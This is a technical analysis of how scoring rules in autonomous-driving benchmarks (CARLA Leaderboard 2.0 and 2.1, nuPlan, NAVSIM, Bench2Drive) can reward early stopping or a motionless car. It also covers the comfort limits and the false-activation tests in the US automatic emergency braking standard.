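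SimLingo-BASE, the entry that *SimLingo* submitted to the official server, also used early stopping. It stopped after a set distance, but only when the steering was nearly straight, so that it would not stop in the middle of a junction. Because the test routes were secret, its developers used a formula to estimate a rough range of distances, then compared four of them on the server.

| Stopping distance | Driving score |
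|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

Repeated submissions show that the apparent half-point difference between the last two is noise. Three runs of the 2,100-metre version scored 6.9, 5.5 and 5.3, with a mean of 5.9 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Three runs of the 2,400-metre version scored 6.4, 6.3 and 4.8, with a mean of 5.83 and a standard deviation of 0.90. The means differ by less than a tenth of either standard deviation.

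The same noise affects the ranking. The published score of 6.87 is 33% above TransFuser++'s 5.18 on the same track, but it is the highest of three attempts. Using the mean of 5.9 reduces the lead to 14%, which is less than one standard deviation. Moving the stopping point from 1,300 to 2,100 metres added almost three points, or about two using the mean, so where a car stopped could matter more than the difference between the two leading systems.

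Both teams disclosed what they had done. Zimmerlin and colleagues argue that every good submission must have used a form of early stopping, "explicitly or implicitly", because none completed much more than 18% of its routes. But low completion is weak evidence that a team meant to stop early. A version of TransFuser++ built for the old Leaderboard completed 8.5% of its routes and scored 0.58, probably because it got stuck.

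Another possible defence of early stopping is that some hazards are unavoidable, so a car that drives on is penalised for other people's mistakes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Leaderboard for failing to separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones, such as when a vehicle cuts in too close for any car to brake in time. But PDM-Lite's score of 99 on the single-scenario routes suggests that a driver with complete information can avoid nearly all the hazards in version 2.0. A car that relies on cameras may still meet some it cannot see in time.

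### Two ways to remove the incentive

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing the accumulated penalty with the rate per kilometre:

normalised driving score = route completion × I

If a car's infraction rate stays constant, so does I, and the score is proportional to the distance driven.

This change alone would raise all the scores, so for their published results they multiplied every coefficient by 0.2. A collision with a vehicle then counts as 0.12 instead of 0.60. On this scale TransFuser++ scores 4.94 when it tries to finish. When it stops early, its average completion multiplied by its average coefficient is about 2.1, which reverses the ranking of the two strategies.

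The organisers chose a different formula, which took effect in March 2025. Their announcement, *CARLA AD Leaderboard 2.1*, explains that participants had learned to end the simulation after a certain share of the route, since "continuing to move risks higher penalties than staying still". Teams were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their software. The routes and scenarios stayed the same, but the organisers advise against comparing scores from the two versions.

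The new penalty, in the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, has the same form as the one in *Safety2Drive*:

infraction penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficient × number of infractions)

The coefficients for pedestrians (1.0), other vehicles (0.70) and red lights (0.40) are also the same. The coefficient is 0.60 for hitting a static object and 0.25 for running a stop sign. The maximum speed penalty is 0.40 for each quarter of the route.

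The new penalty is the reciprocal of a sum that grows linearly with the number of infractions, so each further infraction lowers the score by less than the one before. The organisers call the change linear, but that is true only of the sum. The first infraction lowers the score about as much as in version 2.0. A single vehicle collision leaves 1 / 1.7 = 0.59 of the score, compared with 0.60 before. Ten collisions leave 1 / 8 = 0.125, compared with 0.006.

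Suppose a car collects c penalty points per kilometre at a constant rate. Its score after a fraction x of the route is

score = 100x / (1 + cLx)

and the slope is 100 / (1 + cLx)², which is always positive. Driving further therefore always raises the score, however often the car crashes.

The next table applies all three formulas to a car with 1.65 evenly spaced vehicle collisions per kilometre on a 10.295 km route. The normalised score uses the original coefficients, without the factor of 0.2.

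| Share of route driven | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 7.2 | 21.5 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 7.8 | 43.0 |

Version 2.1 no longer rewards stopping early, but it still gives little reward for continuing. Driving the second half of the route adds 0.6 points, which is less than the spread in scores between identical submissions under the old formula. The normalised score rewards finishing the route much more strongly.

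However, 43 out of 100 is a high score for a car that has had 17 collisions, which is one argument for the harsher coefficients that Zimmerlin and colleagues used.

### When stopping still pays under version 2.1

The proof that driving further always helps depends on a constant infraction rate. Real routes have easy and hard stretches, and a car may be able to detect a hard one ahead.

Suppose a car has driven 80% of its route without an infraction and would hit one vehicle in the last fifth. By the published formula, it scores 80 × 1 = 80 if it stops and 100 / 1.7 = 58.8 if it finishes. Version 2.0 would have given it 80 and 60, so the revision makes little difference here.

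Stopping early can give a higher average score even when the collision ahead is not certain. If its probability is q, finishing the route scores 100 − 41.2q on average, which is less than the 80 points for stopping at 80% of the route once q exceeds 49%. At 95% of the route, stopping scores higher once q exceeds about 12%. Before 58.8% of the route, finishing scores higher even if the collision is certain, as long as it is the only one.

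More generally, suppose a car has S penalty points so far and would collect a more by finishing. Finishing gives the higher score only if

a < (1 + S)(1 − x) / x

The right-hand side grows with S, so continuing is more worthwhile for a car with a worse record. The next table shows this for cars that have completed 80% of the route and would hit one more vehicle before the end.

| Vehicle collisions so far | Score if it stops | Score if it finishes |
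|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 58.8 |
| 1 | 47.1 | 41.7 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 26.3 |
| 5 | 17.8 | 19.2 |

To protect its score, a car should stop early if it has a clean record but carry on if it has already had three collisions. The incentive to stop is strongest for the cars that a benchmark should test on the hard part of the route.

This problem is mostly theoretical for the systems that Koran and colleagues tested, but it will matter more as cars improve. A car that averages 1.6 collisions per kilometre has almost no chance of reaching the last fifth of a 12 km route without a collision.

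Two other rules in version 2.1 do not prevent this. One is the speed penalty, which applies only when the car completes each quarter of the route. A car that stops for good at 80% has already passed the third check, at 75%, and never reaches the fourth, so it gets no speed penalty for stopping. The rule can also encourage stopping. If the car has been fast enough so far but would get the full speed penalty for the last quarter, finishing without a collision scores 100 / 1.4 = 71, while stopping at 80% scores 80.

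The other rule ends a run when the car takes no action for 180 seconds. The criteria list no penalty coefficient for this, so a car can stop early and keep the score it had at that point. The main risk is that something hits the car during those three minutes. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a pedestrian who walked into their stationary car after it had collided with another vehicle, and the simulator counted this as a second collision.

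Penalizing the 180-second stop would help. With a penalty of 0.40, which version 2.1 applies when a car fails to get through a blocked scenario within four minutes, the invented car would score 80 / 1.4 = 57 by stopping at 80% of the route, just below the 58.8 for finishing. It would still gain by stopping at 90%, where it would score 64. For a car facing one vehicle collision, only a penalty of at least 0.70 would remove the incentive to stop, wherever it is on the route. But the software can't distinguish a car that stops deliberately from one trapped behind a crash, so a penalty that high would also penalize cars that were merely unlucky.

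The normalised score uses infractions per kilometre, so it handles this case better on long routes, where one collision is a small part of the record. On a route of 10 km, one collision gives I = 0.60^(1/10) = 0.95, so the car scores 95 by finishing and 80 by stopping. With the harsher coefficient of 0.12, finishing scores only 81, so the advantage almost disappears. On a 1 km route, stopping scores higher even with the original coefficient, at 80 against 60 for finishing.

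### Results since the revision

Few results exist under the version 2.1 formula, partly because the official test server has been out of use. *SimLingo* reports that the Leaderboard closed temporarily in June 2024, before the full SimLingo model could be submitted. The server was still inactive when Koran and colleagues published their study in March 2026, so they used the public validation routes. They applied the 2.1 formula, switched off all early stopping, and attributed the earlier official results of both leading systems to a flawed formula.

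They tested a module that checks the video for signs of an approaching collision and passes a risk score to the driving system. They added it to TransFuser++ both by briefly retraining an existing model and by training a new one from scratch.

| Car | Route completion | Collisions per km | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 39.3% | 1.65 | 0.182 | 4.44 |
| With module, retrained | 41.9% | 1.61 | 0.217 | 5.07 |
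| With module, from scratch | 46.4% | 1.58 | 0.199 | 4.88 |

The scores under version 2.1 are about as low as the best ones under version 2.0, but they come from cars that drive as far as they can. Driving further is no longer a handicap in itself. The car trained from scratch went furthest and had the fewest collisions per kilometre, but it came second because it committed more infractions of other kinds.

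The retrained module raised the score by 0.63 points, which is less than SimLingo-BASE's score varied between submissions. To account for this variation, Koran and colleagues ran each car three times and compared the results route by route, which removes the differences in difficulty between routes. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the comparison covered only 20 routes.

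Other researchers have adopted the normalised score. On the same validation routes, Gerstenecker and colleagues report 61.55 for PDM-Lite and 28.6 for PlanT 2.0, which gets the positions of other road users directly from the simulator. The two complete almost the same share of their routes, 92.4% and 90.6% respectively, so the gap in score comes almost entirely from infractions. TransFuser++, which relies on its sensors, completes 68.5% and scores 4.94.

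*BLUE* (2026) describes how the old multiplication is still used in Longest6 v2, a benchmark of 36 CARLA routes of 1 to 2 km, and notes that longer routes make the score more sensitive to infractions. Early stopping is less of a danger at that length because a car would need about two vehicle collisions per route to benefit. PlanT 2.0, which completed 98.8% of its routes there and scored 74.7, is far below that rate. A weaker car on the same routes could still raise its score by stopping early.

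## nuPlan, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive: progress and comfort in the score

nuPlan, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive are widely used research benchmarks that measure progress and comfort as well as safety. nuPlan and NAVSIM start their tests from recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive uses short routes in the CARLA simulator. nuPlan gives a car that doesn't move a score of zero, while NAVSIM only deducts points. Bench2Drive gives it a driving score of zero and, separately, a perfect mark for comfort.

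### nuPlan's progress gate

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, present nuPlan, which combines 1,282 hours of human driving recorded in four cities with a simulator that turns moments from the recordings into tests. In each test, a planner takes over the car from the human driver for 15 seconds. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car.

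The score for a run is the product of four gates, multiplied by a weighted average of four other measures. The gates set the score to zero if the car

- causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, or with more than one object such as a traffic cone;
- leaves the drivable area;
- drives more than 6 metres against oncoming traffic;
- makes too little progress towards its destination.

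Hitting a single object or driving between 2 and 6 metres against traffic halves the score. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) gives the threshold for the last gate as 20% of the human driver's progress in the same scene.

The weighted measures are time to collision (weight 5), progress relative to the human driver (5), compliance with the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A motionless car that nothing approaches gets 11 of the 16 points, as it did under the reward Jaeger and colleagues tried, which had the same weights. It would score 69 out of 100 if the progress gate did not reduce its score to 0.

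The collision gate doesn't discourage stopping. nuPlan doesn't penalize a car for being hit from behind or while stationary, so a car that stops in fast traffic keeps a perfect collision score even if another vehicle runs into it from behind.

Staying still is sometimes right, for example in a queue. nuPlan does not penalise low progress if the human driver moved less than 0.1 metres, so a car that also waits can get full marks.

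### A car at constant speed

Karnchanachari and colleagues tested a Simple Planner that drives in a straight line at constant speed and slows down only if it exceeds a maximum. In some scenes it comes close to a planner that always stays still, which they did not test. The Simple Planner scored 0.32 when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 0.37 when they reacted. A planner that follows its lane and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead scored 0.73 and 0.76 under the same two conditions.

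One of the 14 scene types is "stationary in traffic". The Simple Planner holds a constant speed, so if the car is stationary when the run begins, it stays there. It scored 0.71 in these scenes with recorded traffic, against 0.97 for the lane-following planner. A motionless car should score close to 1 where the human driver also stayed still and 0 where the driver moved off, so the average suggests that the driver stayed still in roughly seven runs out of ten.

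The progress gate also affects planners that make enough progress in most runs. In the 2023 nuPlan challenge, the winning planner made too little progress in only 0.6% of the runs with recorded traffic, while the third-placed entry, Pegasus, did so in 7.1%. Pegasus averaged 92.6% on the collision gate, so lack of progress lowered its score about as much as collisions did.

A car that covers exactly 20% of the human driver's distance, just enough to pass the gate, and makes no other mistakes still scores (5 + 1 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 0.75, about the same as the lane-following planner. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their measures reward conservative driving, and that a planner that only avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one that tries to drive like a person.

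Comparing the car's progress with a human driver's can also set too high a standard. Dauner and colleagues found that the recorded drivers often exceeded the speed limit. In those cases, a planner loses points either for making less progress than the driver or for speeding. Their own planner averaged 90 to 92% on progress, and they consider a perfect score practically impossible.

### NAVSIM: progress without a gate

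*NAVSIM* (2024) uses recordings from the same source to test systems that drive from camera images and other sensor data. The system plans the next four seconds once. A simulator then carries out the plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The original score is

PDM score = collision gate × drivable-area gate × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model. The score comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that generates 15 possible paths by combining three positions in the lane with five target speeds. It scores each path and drives the best one. Its scoring closely follows nuPlan's but leaves out the progress gate, because a planner on the road has no record of how far a human driver would have gone. NAVSIM uses this scoring and also leaves out the gate, although it has a recording of the human driver.

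A motionless car that nothing approaches therefore scores

(5 × 0 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.58

or 58 out of 100. On NAVSIM's standard test scenes, this would put it well ahead of a car that keeps its speed and direction.

| Driver | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19.4% | 20.6 |
| Motionless (calculated) | 0% | 58.3 |
| Small network that sees no images | 62.8% | 65.6 |
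| TransFuser | 79.2% | 84.0 |
| Human driver | 87.5% | 94.8 |

The calculated figure applies to a car that is already stationary when the test begins. A car that is moving at the start makes some progress while it brakes. From 36 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² takes 12.5 metres. If the reference distance is 40 metres, the car gets 31% for progress and scores 71.

*S2Planner* (2026) warns that putting average results into the formula usually gives the wrong total. The constant-speed car's averages would give about 18 instead of 20.6, because a failed gate removes all the other points in the same scene. Averages give the right total for the motionless car because it is assumed to pass both gates in every scene.

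Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) also tested planners that brake constantly, although not as a check on the score. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* lists eight planners with constant acceleration, which they used to study how well the PDM score predicts results in longer simulations. Four of these planners slow down at 1 or 2 m/s², which would stop a car travelling at 36 km/h in ten or five seconds, respectively. The paper plots their results with those of other planners but gives no separate scores for them.

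### The reference planner and scenes with little room

NAVSIM measures progress against PDM-Closed instead of the human driver. The progress score is the car's distance along the route divided by the distance PDM-Closed could safely cover, capped at 100%. *FlowR2A* (2026) notes that the scorer uses the reference path only to measure progress, so a car loses no points for taking a different path.

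PDM-Closed has exact information about the surrounding traffic and uses acceleration settings that favour progress. Human drivers cover only 87.5% of its distance on average, which lowers their score by 12.5 × 5 / 12 = 5.2 points, almost all of what they lose. By this standard, ordinary human driving is slightly too slow. The reference also changed in NAVSIM version 1.1, which corrected how PDM-Closed selects its path, so the same drive can get a different progress mark than in earlier versions.

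NAVSIM ignores low progress if PDM-Closed could cover less than 5 metres. Five metres in four seconds is an average of 4.5 km/h, so this mainly applies to queues, red lights and blocked roads. A motionless car without infractions then scores 100, whether the scorer gives full marks for progress or leaves the term out of the average. The threshold is far higher than nuPlan's 0.1 metres, so a car that could have moved up 4 metres in a queue loses no points for staying still.

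On the unfiltered recordings, a car that keeps its speed and direction scores 79, against 91 for human drivers, because much of driving is standing still or going straight ahead. The standard test set excludes scenes in which the constant-speed car scored above 80 or the human scored below 80. This removes most scenes where staying still was right, but a motionless car still gets 58 points when it should have driven.

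Changing the weights makes little difference to this problem. The top three entries in the 2024 NAVSIM challenge would have kept their places if progress, time to collision and comfort had counted equally. A motionless car would then have scored 67.

### A gate compared with a weight

The next table shows how each score rises with progress if the car makes no mistakes. nuPlan measures progress against the human driver, and NAVSIM measures it against PDM-Closed. The extended NAVSIM score is a later version with more measures.

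| Share of reference progress | nuPlan | NAVSIM, original | NAVSIM, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 58 | 69 |
| 19% | 0 | 66 | 75 |
| 20% | 75 | 67 | 75 |
| 50% | 84 | 79 | 84 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*Driving on Registers* (2026) notes that the added measures allow compromises, for example between comfort and progress. In NAVSIM, a car that stands still makes such a compromise and loses 42 points.

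Under the original NAVSIM score, a poor planner can score higher by staying still than by driving. Suppose a planner either completes a scene perfectly and scores 100, or fails a gate and scores 0. If its chance of failing is above 42%, staying still gives it a higher expected score. Under nuPlan's rules, staying still scores 0, so trying to drive never lowers the planner's score.

But a single human drive may not be a sensible reference for a gate. Suppose the human driver crossed a junction just before the light turned red and covered 150 metres in 15 seconds. A slightly slower car stops legally at the light after 25 metres. It has made 17% of the human's progress, so nuPlan would give it zero, the same as if it had hit a pedestrian. If progress were a weighted term instead, the car would lose some points for stopping but keep the rest.

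The two methods work best together. The gate in nuPlan excludes cars that hardly move, and the weighted term distinguishes slow cars from faster ones. The weakness is that the score jumps from 0 to 75 at the threshold, so a car moving at one-fifth of normal speed gets most of the available points.

### The extended score favours a motionless car more

*Hydra-MDP++* (2025) extended the PDM score because its developers saw planners run red lights, drift from the centre of the lane and change their plans from moment to moment. None of the added measures concerns progress.

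*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this score in NAVSIM v2. It has four gates: collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. Progress and time to collision each keep a weight of 5, while lane keeping and two comfort measures each have a weight of 2. A motionless car in the middle of its lane can get full marks on every weighted measure except progress, so it scores 11/16, or 69. This is up from 58 because a stationary car can also satisfy the new measures of good driving.

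One of the two comfort measures, history comfort, penalises sudden stops. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) explains that it joins the plan to the last 1.5 seconds of the human driver's motion. A moving car that plans to be stationary immediately would fail, while one that brakes gently could pass. The other measure, extended comfort, requires the differences between plans made at neighbouring moments to stay within set limits, according to *CodeWAM* (2026). A planner that always plans to stand still would therefore pass.

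NAVSIM v2 adds a second stage, which starts the car from several positions near where the human driver was after the first four seconds. The car receives computer-generated images from each position, and the test scores another four-second plan from each. Positions closest to the end of the car's own first plan count most. The final score is the product of the two stage scores, so a motionless car that gets 11/16 in each stage would score 47, or 32 if it failed history comfort in both.

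On the March 2026 public leaderboard for difficult scenes, a score of 47 would have ranked above six of the eleven planners that Cao and colleagues list, and a score of 32 above three. Both scores are idealised, because a car that really stops from driving speed also earns some credit for progress and may break other rules.

On the same leaderboard, progress can matter little among planners that do move. The table gives progress in both stages and, for the second stage, how often the car stayed in the drivable area.

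| Planner | Progress, stage 1 | Progress, stage 2 | Stayed on road, stage 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6 | 84.4% | 89.5% | 75.5% | 31.9 |
| NavFormer | 83.8% | 90.1% | 81.0% | 34.1 |
| ZTRS | 66.6% | 63.5% | 90.4% | 48.1 |
| SimScale | 69.6% | 75.8% | 94.2% | 53.2 |
| DrivoR | 75.4% | 75.7% | 91.6% | 54.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 100% | 100% | 90.6% | 56.6 |

ZTRS covers only about two-thirds of the reference distance but scores far higher than NavFormer, which covers much more. This ranking is reasonable because NavFormer leaves the road about twice as often as ZTRS in the second stage. But readers can't tell from the score alone that ZTRS is slow, so they also need the progress figures. PDM-Closed's progress is 100% because the reference distance is its own.

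Published extended scores are not always comparable. NAVSIM v2 ignores a planner's violation if the human driver broke a rule in the same scene, to avoid penalising a car for briefly crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates scores from before and after a correction to this exemption, because both are in use. Cao and colleagues also discourage reporting the extended score on the older test set without the second stage.

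### Bench2Drive: speed beside the driving score

Jia, Yang and colleagues introduced Bench2Drive in 2024. It has 220 short routes in CARLA, five for each of 44 types of traffic situation. Its driving score is similar to the CARLA Leaderboard's, and its success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in the allotted time without a violation. A motionless car gets zero for both.

A third measure, efficiency, compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic. The software makes this comparison at 20 checkpoints, one for every 5% of the route, and averages the results (*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). A value above 100 means the car was faster than the nearby traffic (*Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

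Bench2Drive reports efficiency separately, so readers can see whether a car earned its driving score by driving very slowly. The driving score still depends on how far the car got and how many rules it broke, but slow driving no longer lowers it unless the car runs out of time, as in version 1.0 of the Leaderboard.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight driving models on all 220 routes. For UniAD and VAD, they corrected two faults in how the benchmark steers the car and gives it directions.

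| Model | Driving score | Efficiency | Time stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 96.6 | 251 | 20% |
| TFv6 | 94.5 | 207 | 20% |
| SimLingo | 87.7 | 226 | 32% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87.2 | 212 | 7% |
| CaRL | 81.8 | 178 | 25% |
| Orion | 75.3 | 152 | 23% |
| VAD | 46.2 | 153 | 48% |
| UniAD | 37.6 | 135 | 46% |

Driving score and efficiency usually agree (r = 0.85), partly because cars that stall do not complete their routes. But TFv6, a recent version of TransFuser, is second on driving score and only fourth on efficiency. Orion and VAD are almost equally efficient, although Orion's driving score is 29 points higher. In *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the paper's own model, ADT, has the best driving score of the models compared (77.9), but CIL++ is the most efficient, with a driving score of only 59.5.

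Efficiency is a poor measure of whether a car stands still. VAD was stationary for almost half of its driving time, yet its efficiency was 153. This is probably because a car that stops for good never reaches its next checkpoint, so the average leaves out the final standstill. A car that never moves reaches no checkpoints, so its efficiency depends on how the software handles an empty list.

Efficiency also has no upper limit. PDM-Lite's 251 means it drove about two and a half times as fast as the traffic around it. Some of that traffic may have been slow or stopped as part of the test, so the car was not necessarily speeding. However, treating higher values as better rewards a car for driving faster than the traffic.

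Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also tested a car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s (18 km/h) and steers towards the next point on its route. On a ten-route subset, it had a driving score of 48.6 and succeeded on two routes. Two well-known driving models, UniAD and VAD, scored 53.4 and 52.4 on the same routes with Bench2Drive's standard settings, less than five points above a car that never reacts to traffic.

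### Where the comfort limits come from

The comfort limits that SimLingo lists (2.40 m/s² forwards, 4.05 m/s² for braking and 4.89 m/s² sideways) come from nuPlan, and all three benchmarks use them. The benchmarks also limit how fast the car turns, how quickly that turning speed changes, and both forward and overall jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). In nuPlan and the original NAVSIM score, a car that exceeds even one limit at any moment gets no comfort points for the whole run.

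The limits come from recorded human driving. Karnchanachari and colleagues told their drivers to drive naturally and safely, so the limits roughly describe what careful drivers do rather than the point at which passengers start to feel uncomfortable.

The comfort limits allow brisk driving. Within them, a car can accelerate from 0 to 50 km/h in 5.8 seconds and brake from 50 km/h to a standstill in 3.4 seconds. It can also go round the 50-metre roundabout from the four-car example at 56 km/h, whereas the car circling in that example was driving at 40 km/h.

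Aghajanzadeh and colleagues cite work in which de Winkel and colleagues linked discomfort to acceleration and jerk, and found that the direction of the motion matters as well as its strength. This is some evidence for using both measures and for setting separate limits on braking and sideways motion, but it does not validate these particular values. A pass/fail limit is also crude, because discomfort grows gradually. For example, a car that brakes once at 4.1 m/s² fails, even though one that brakes at 4.0 m/s² at every corner passes.

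Errors in Bench2Drive's code help explain why its comfort score followed the time spent stationary so closely. The code was written for ten measurements per second, but CARLA provides twenty, which doubled the calculated jerk. It also compared turning speeds in degrees with limits in radians, so the speeds looked about 57 times too high. As a result, almost every second of driving failed the comfort check.

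Correcting the code alone weakened the relationship but did not eliminate it (r = 0.66). Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also divided each route into 100 equal parts to score comfort by distance.

The two changes together alter which models look comfortable.

| Model | Original comfort | Corrected comfort |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 46.0 | 37.2 |
| UniAD | 39.3 | 72.9 |
| SimLingo | 31.7 | 25.9 |
| Orion | 14.8 | 76.0 |
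| SparseDriveV2 | 7.8 | 50.3 |

VAD drops from first place among the eight models to fifth, and Orion rises from seventh to first. Other 2026 papers still report the original measure. In *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), the older model TCP has a comfort score of 47.8, higher than any in the table, but an efficiency of only 54 and a driving score of 40.7. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* attributes one TCP version's high comfort score to the comfortable seconds it accumulates while making little progress.

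### How much the comfort limits restrain rushing

With the corrected measure, models that drove faster than the surrounding traffic tended to be less comfortable (r = −0.69), but with only eight models this result is suggestive, not conclusive (p = 0.054). One would expect this pattern if speed measures lead to harsher driving, which the comfort limits are meant to discourage.

Comfort criteria discourage rough driving more strongly when they have more weight. In nuPlan and the original NAVSIM score, comfort has a weight of 2 and progress a weight of 5, so breaking a comfort limit lowers the score as much as losing 40 percentage points of progress. Few cars could gain that much by driving roughly, so the penalty is enough to deter the first violation. But a car that has already exceeded one limit loses no more points by braking or accelerating harder for the rest of the run.

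Comfort barely distinguishes the planners in the original NAVSIM tests, because nearly all of them score 100%, including the car that keeps a constant speed and collides in about a third of the scenes. On the harder NAVSIM v2 scenes, PDM-Closed has the lowest history comfort of the eleven planners in both stages, at 88% and 92%, but still has the highest overall score, helped by full marks for progress.

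## Automatic emergency braking: testing that the car does not brake for nothing

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent crash and the driver has not braked hard enough. It is far more common than self-driving software. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, about 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had some form of it. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the United States.)

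A system that braked hard for everything its sensors detected would avoid every collision on a test track, but nobody could drive the car in traffic. Regulators therefore add tests in which the car must not brake, and the US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, includes these alongside tests in which it must. NHTSA adopted the rule in May 2024 for cars and light trucks, and estimated it would save at least 362 lives a year.

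### The collision tests

The legal text is *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. In each test, a car approaches a dummy vehicle or pedestrian and must warn the driver and brake without touching the dummy. In some runs the driver brakes too gently, and the system must supply the rest of the braking.

| Target | Speed, driver does not brake | Speed, driver brakes |
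|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Vehicle that starts to brake | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | not tested |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | not tested |
| Pedestrian standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | not tested |
| Pedestrian walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | not tested |

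A motionless car gets no result, because the car must drive at 10 km/h or more for at least a minute before testing. The same condition rules out a system that brakes constantly on an empty road, but not one that drives normally until it detects an object and then brakes far too early.

In a test at 80 km/h, the car starts its run 111 metres from a stopped vehicle, five seconds before it would hit it. If the system immediately warns the driver and brakes at 8 m/s², the car stops after about 31 metres, 80 metres short of the vehicle. It passes the test, as does a car that stops one metre short. Nobody is driving behind it on the test track, so stopping too early has no consequences.

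### A steel plate and a gap between parked cars

In the first false-activation test, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind road crews use to cover a trench. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the second, the car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles with 4.5 metres between them. Both tests take place in daylight at 80 km/h.

The car passes if automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g to the peak deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. One g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², so the limit is about 2.45 m/s², well below the 4.05 m/s² that nuPlan allows for comfortable braking.

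Testers run each test with and without the driver braking. When the driver brakes, they press the pedal 1.1 seconds before the car would reach the plate or the parked vehicles, about 24 metres away at that speed. The driver's braking alone would slow the car at an average of 0.4 g. Testers use this version to check that the system does not mistake light braking for an emergency response and turn it into a full stop.

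The standard's collision tests cover 20 combinations of target, lighting and braking, most of them over a range of speeds. Its false-activation tests cover only four. A system that brakes hard for every object would pass the first 20 and fail the other four. It would fail the standard, because a car has to meet every requirement. If the standard averaged the results instead, the system would score 83%.

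### Why the limit is on deceleration

Unlike the acceleration limit in the four-car example, this limit does exclude the degenerate solution, because the unwanted behaviour is braking itself.

Completion time and route completion would be less useful for testing the emergency brake, because the driver chooses the route and the speed. Measuring only the deceleration that the system adds separates its behaviour from the driver's.

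A limit on peak deceleration also catches short, hard braking that a limit on average deceleration could miss. For example, braking at 0.6 g for one second takes 21 km/h off the car's speed, enough to surprise a driver following closely, but the average deceleration over five seconds is only 0.12 g.

The weakness of a peak limit is that it allows long, gentle braking. At 0.24 g, a car needs about 105 metres to stop from 80 km/h, and the run begins 111 metres before the plate. If the system warned the driver and started braking at once, the car could come to a halt in front of a harmless plate and still pass. The same braking would just avoid the stopped vehicle in the collision test at 80 km/h, which starts at the same distance. (Both calculations ignore the moment that brakes take to build up pressure.)

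No manufacturer has an obvious reason to design such a system, but the example shows that a deceleration limit should be paired with a speed requirement. A minimum speed at the steel plate would be enough. The standard also sets no limit on false warnings, so a car that sounds an alarm at every plate can pass.

### The dispute over false braking

Unnecessary braking becomes harder to avoid as the speed at which the system must prevent a crash rises. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² for a stationary obstacle has to start 0.7 seconds before it would hit the obstacle at 40 km/h, but 1.4 seconds before at 80 km/h. In the extra time, the driver might steer away or a vehicle ahead might clear the lane. The system has to brake before either happens, so it will sometimes brake when it didn't need to.

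In 2016, twenty manufacturers voluntarily committed to making AEB standard, but only for speeds up to 40 km/h. The new rule requires cars to avoid vehicles ahead at up to 100 km/h. In its lawsuit against the rule, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and other manufacturers, called the standard "practically impossible with available technology" (Carrier Management, 2025).

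Much of the argument about false braking in the rulemaking concerned whether drivers should be able to turn AEB off. According to NHTSA's (2024) summary of the comments, Honda and the car dealers' association NADA warned that false braking could become substantially more common if drivers could not turn the system off. NADA added that false braking was already a significant source of complaints, and that only 59% of respondents in a Consumer Reports survey were satisfied with their AEB. That figure measures general satisfaction, not how often the cars braked falsely. The suppliers' association MEMA pointed out that many drivers can currently switch AEB off in places where an object or structure predictably triggers it by mistake.

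The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed an off switch. If NHTSA allowed one anyway, the group wanted it to work only when the car was stationary and to require several deliberate steps.

NHTSA sided with the safety group on this point. It accepted that drivers complain about false braking, but did not accept that an off switch was the right fix for the engineering problems of weaker systems. The final rule makes an exception for police vehicles, and allows manufacturers to disable AEB in some situations, such as when the driver selects a towing mode. Refusing a general off switch is reasonable on safety grounds, because a driver who turns the system off also loses its protection in real emergencies. But it makes a low rate of false braking more important, since most drivers will be unable to turn off a system that often brakes for nothing.

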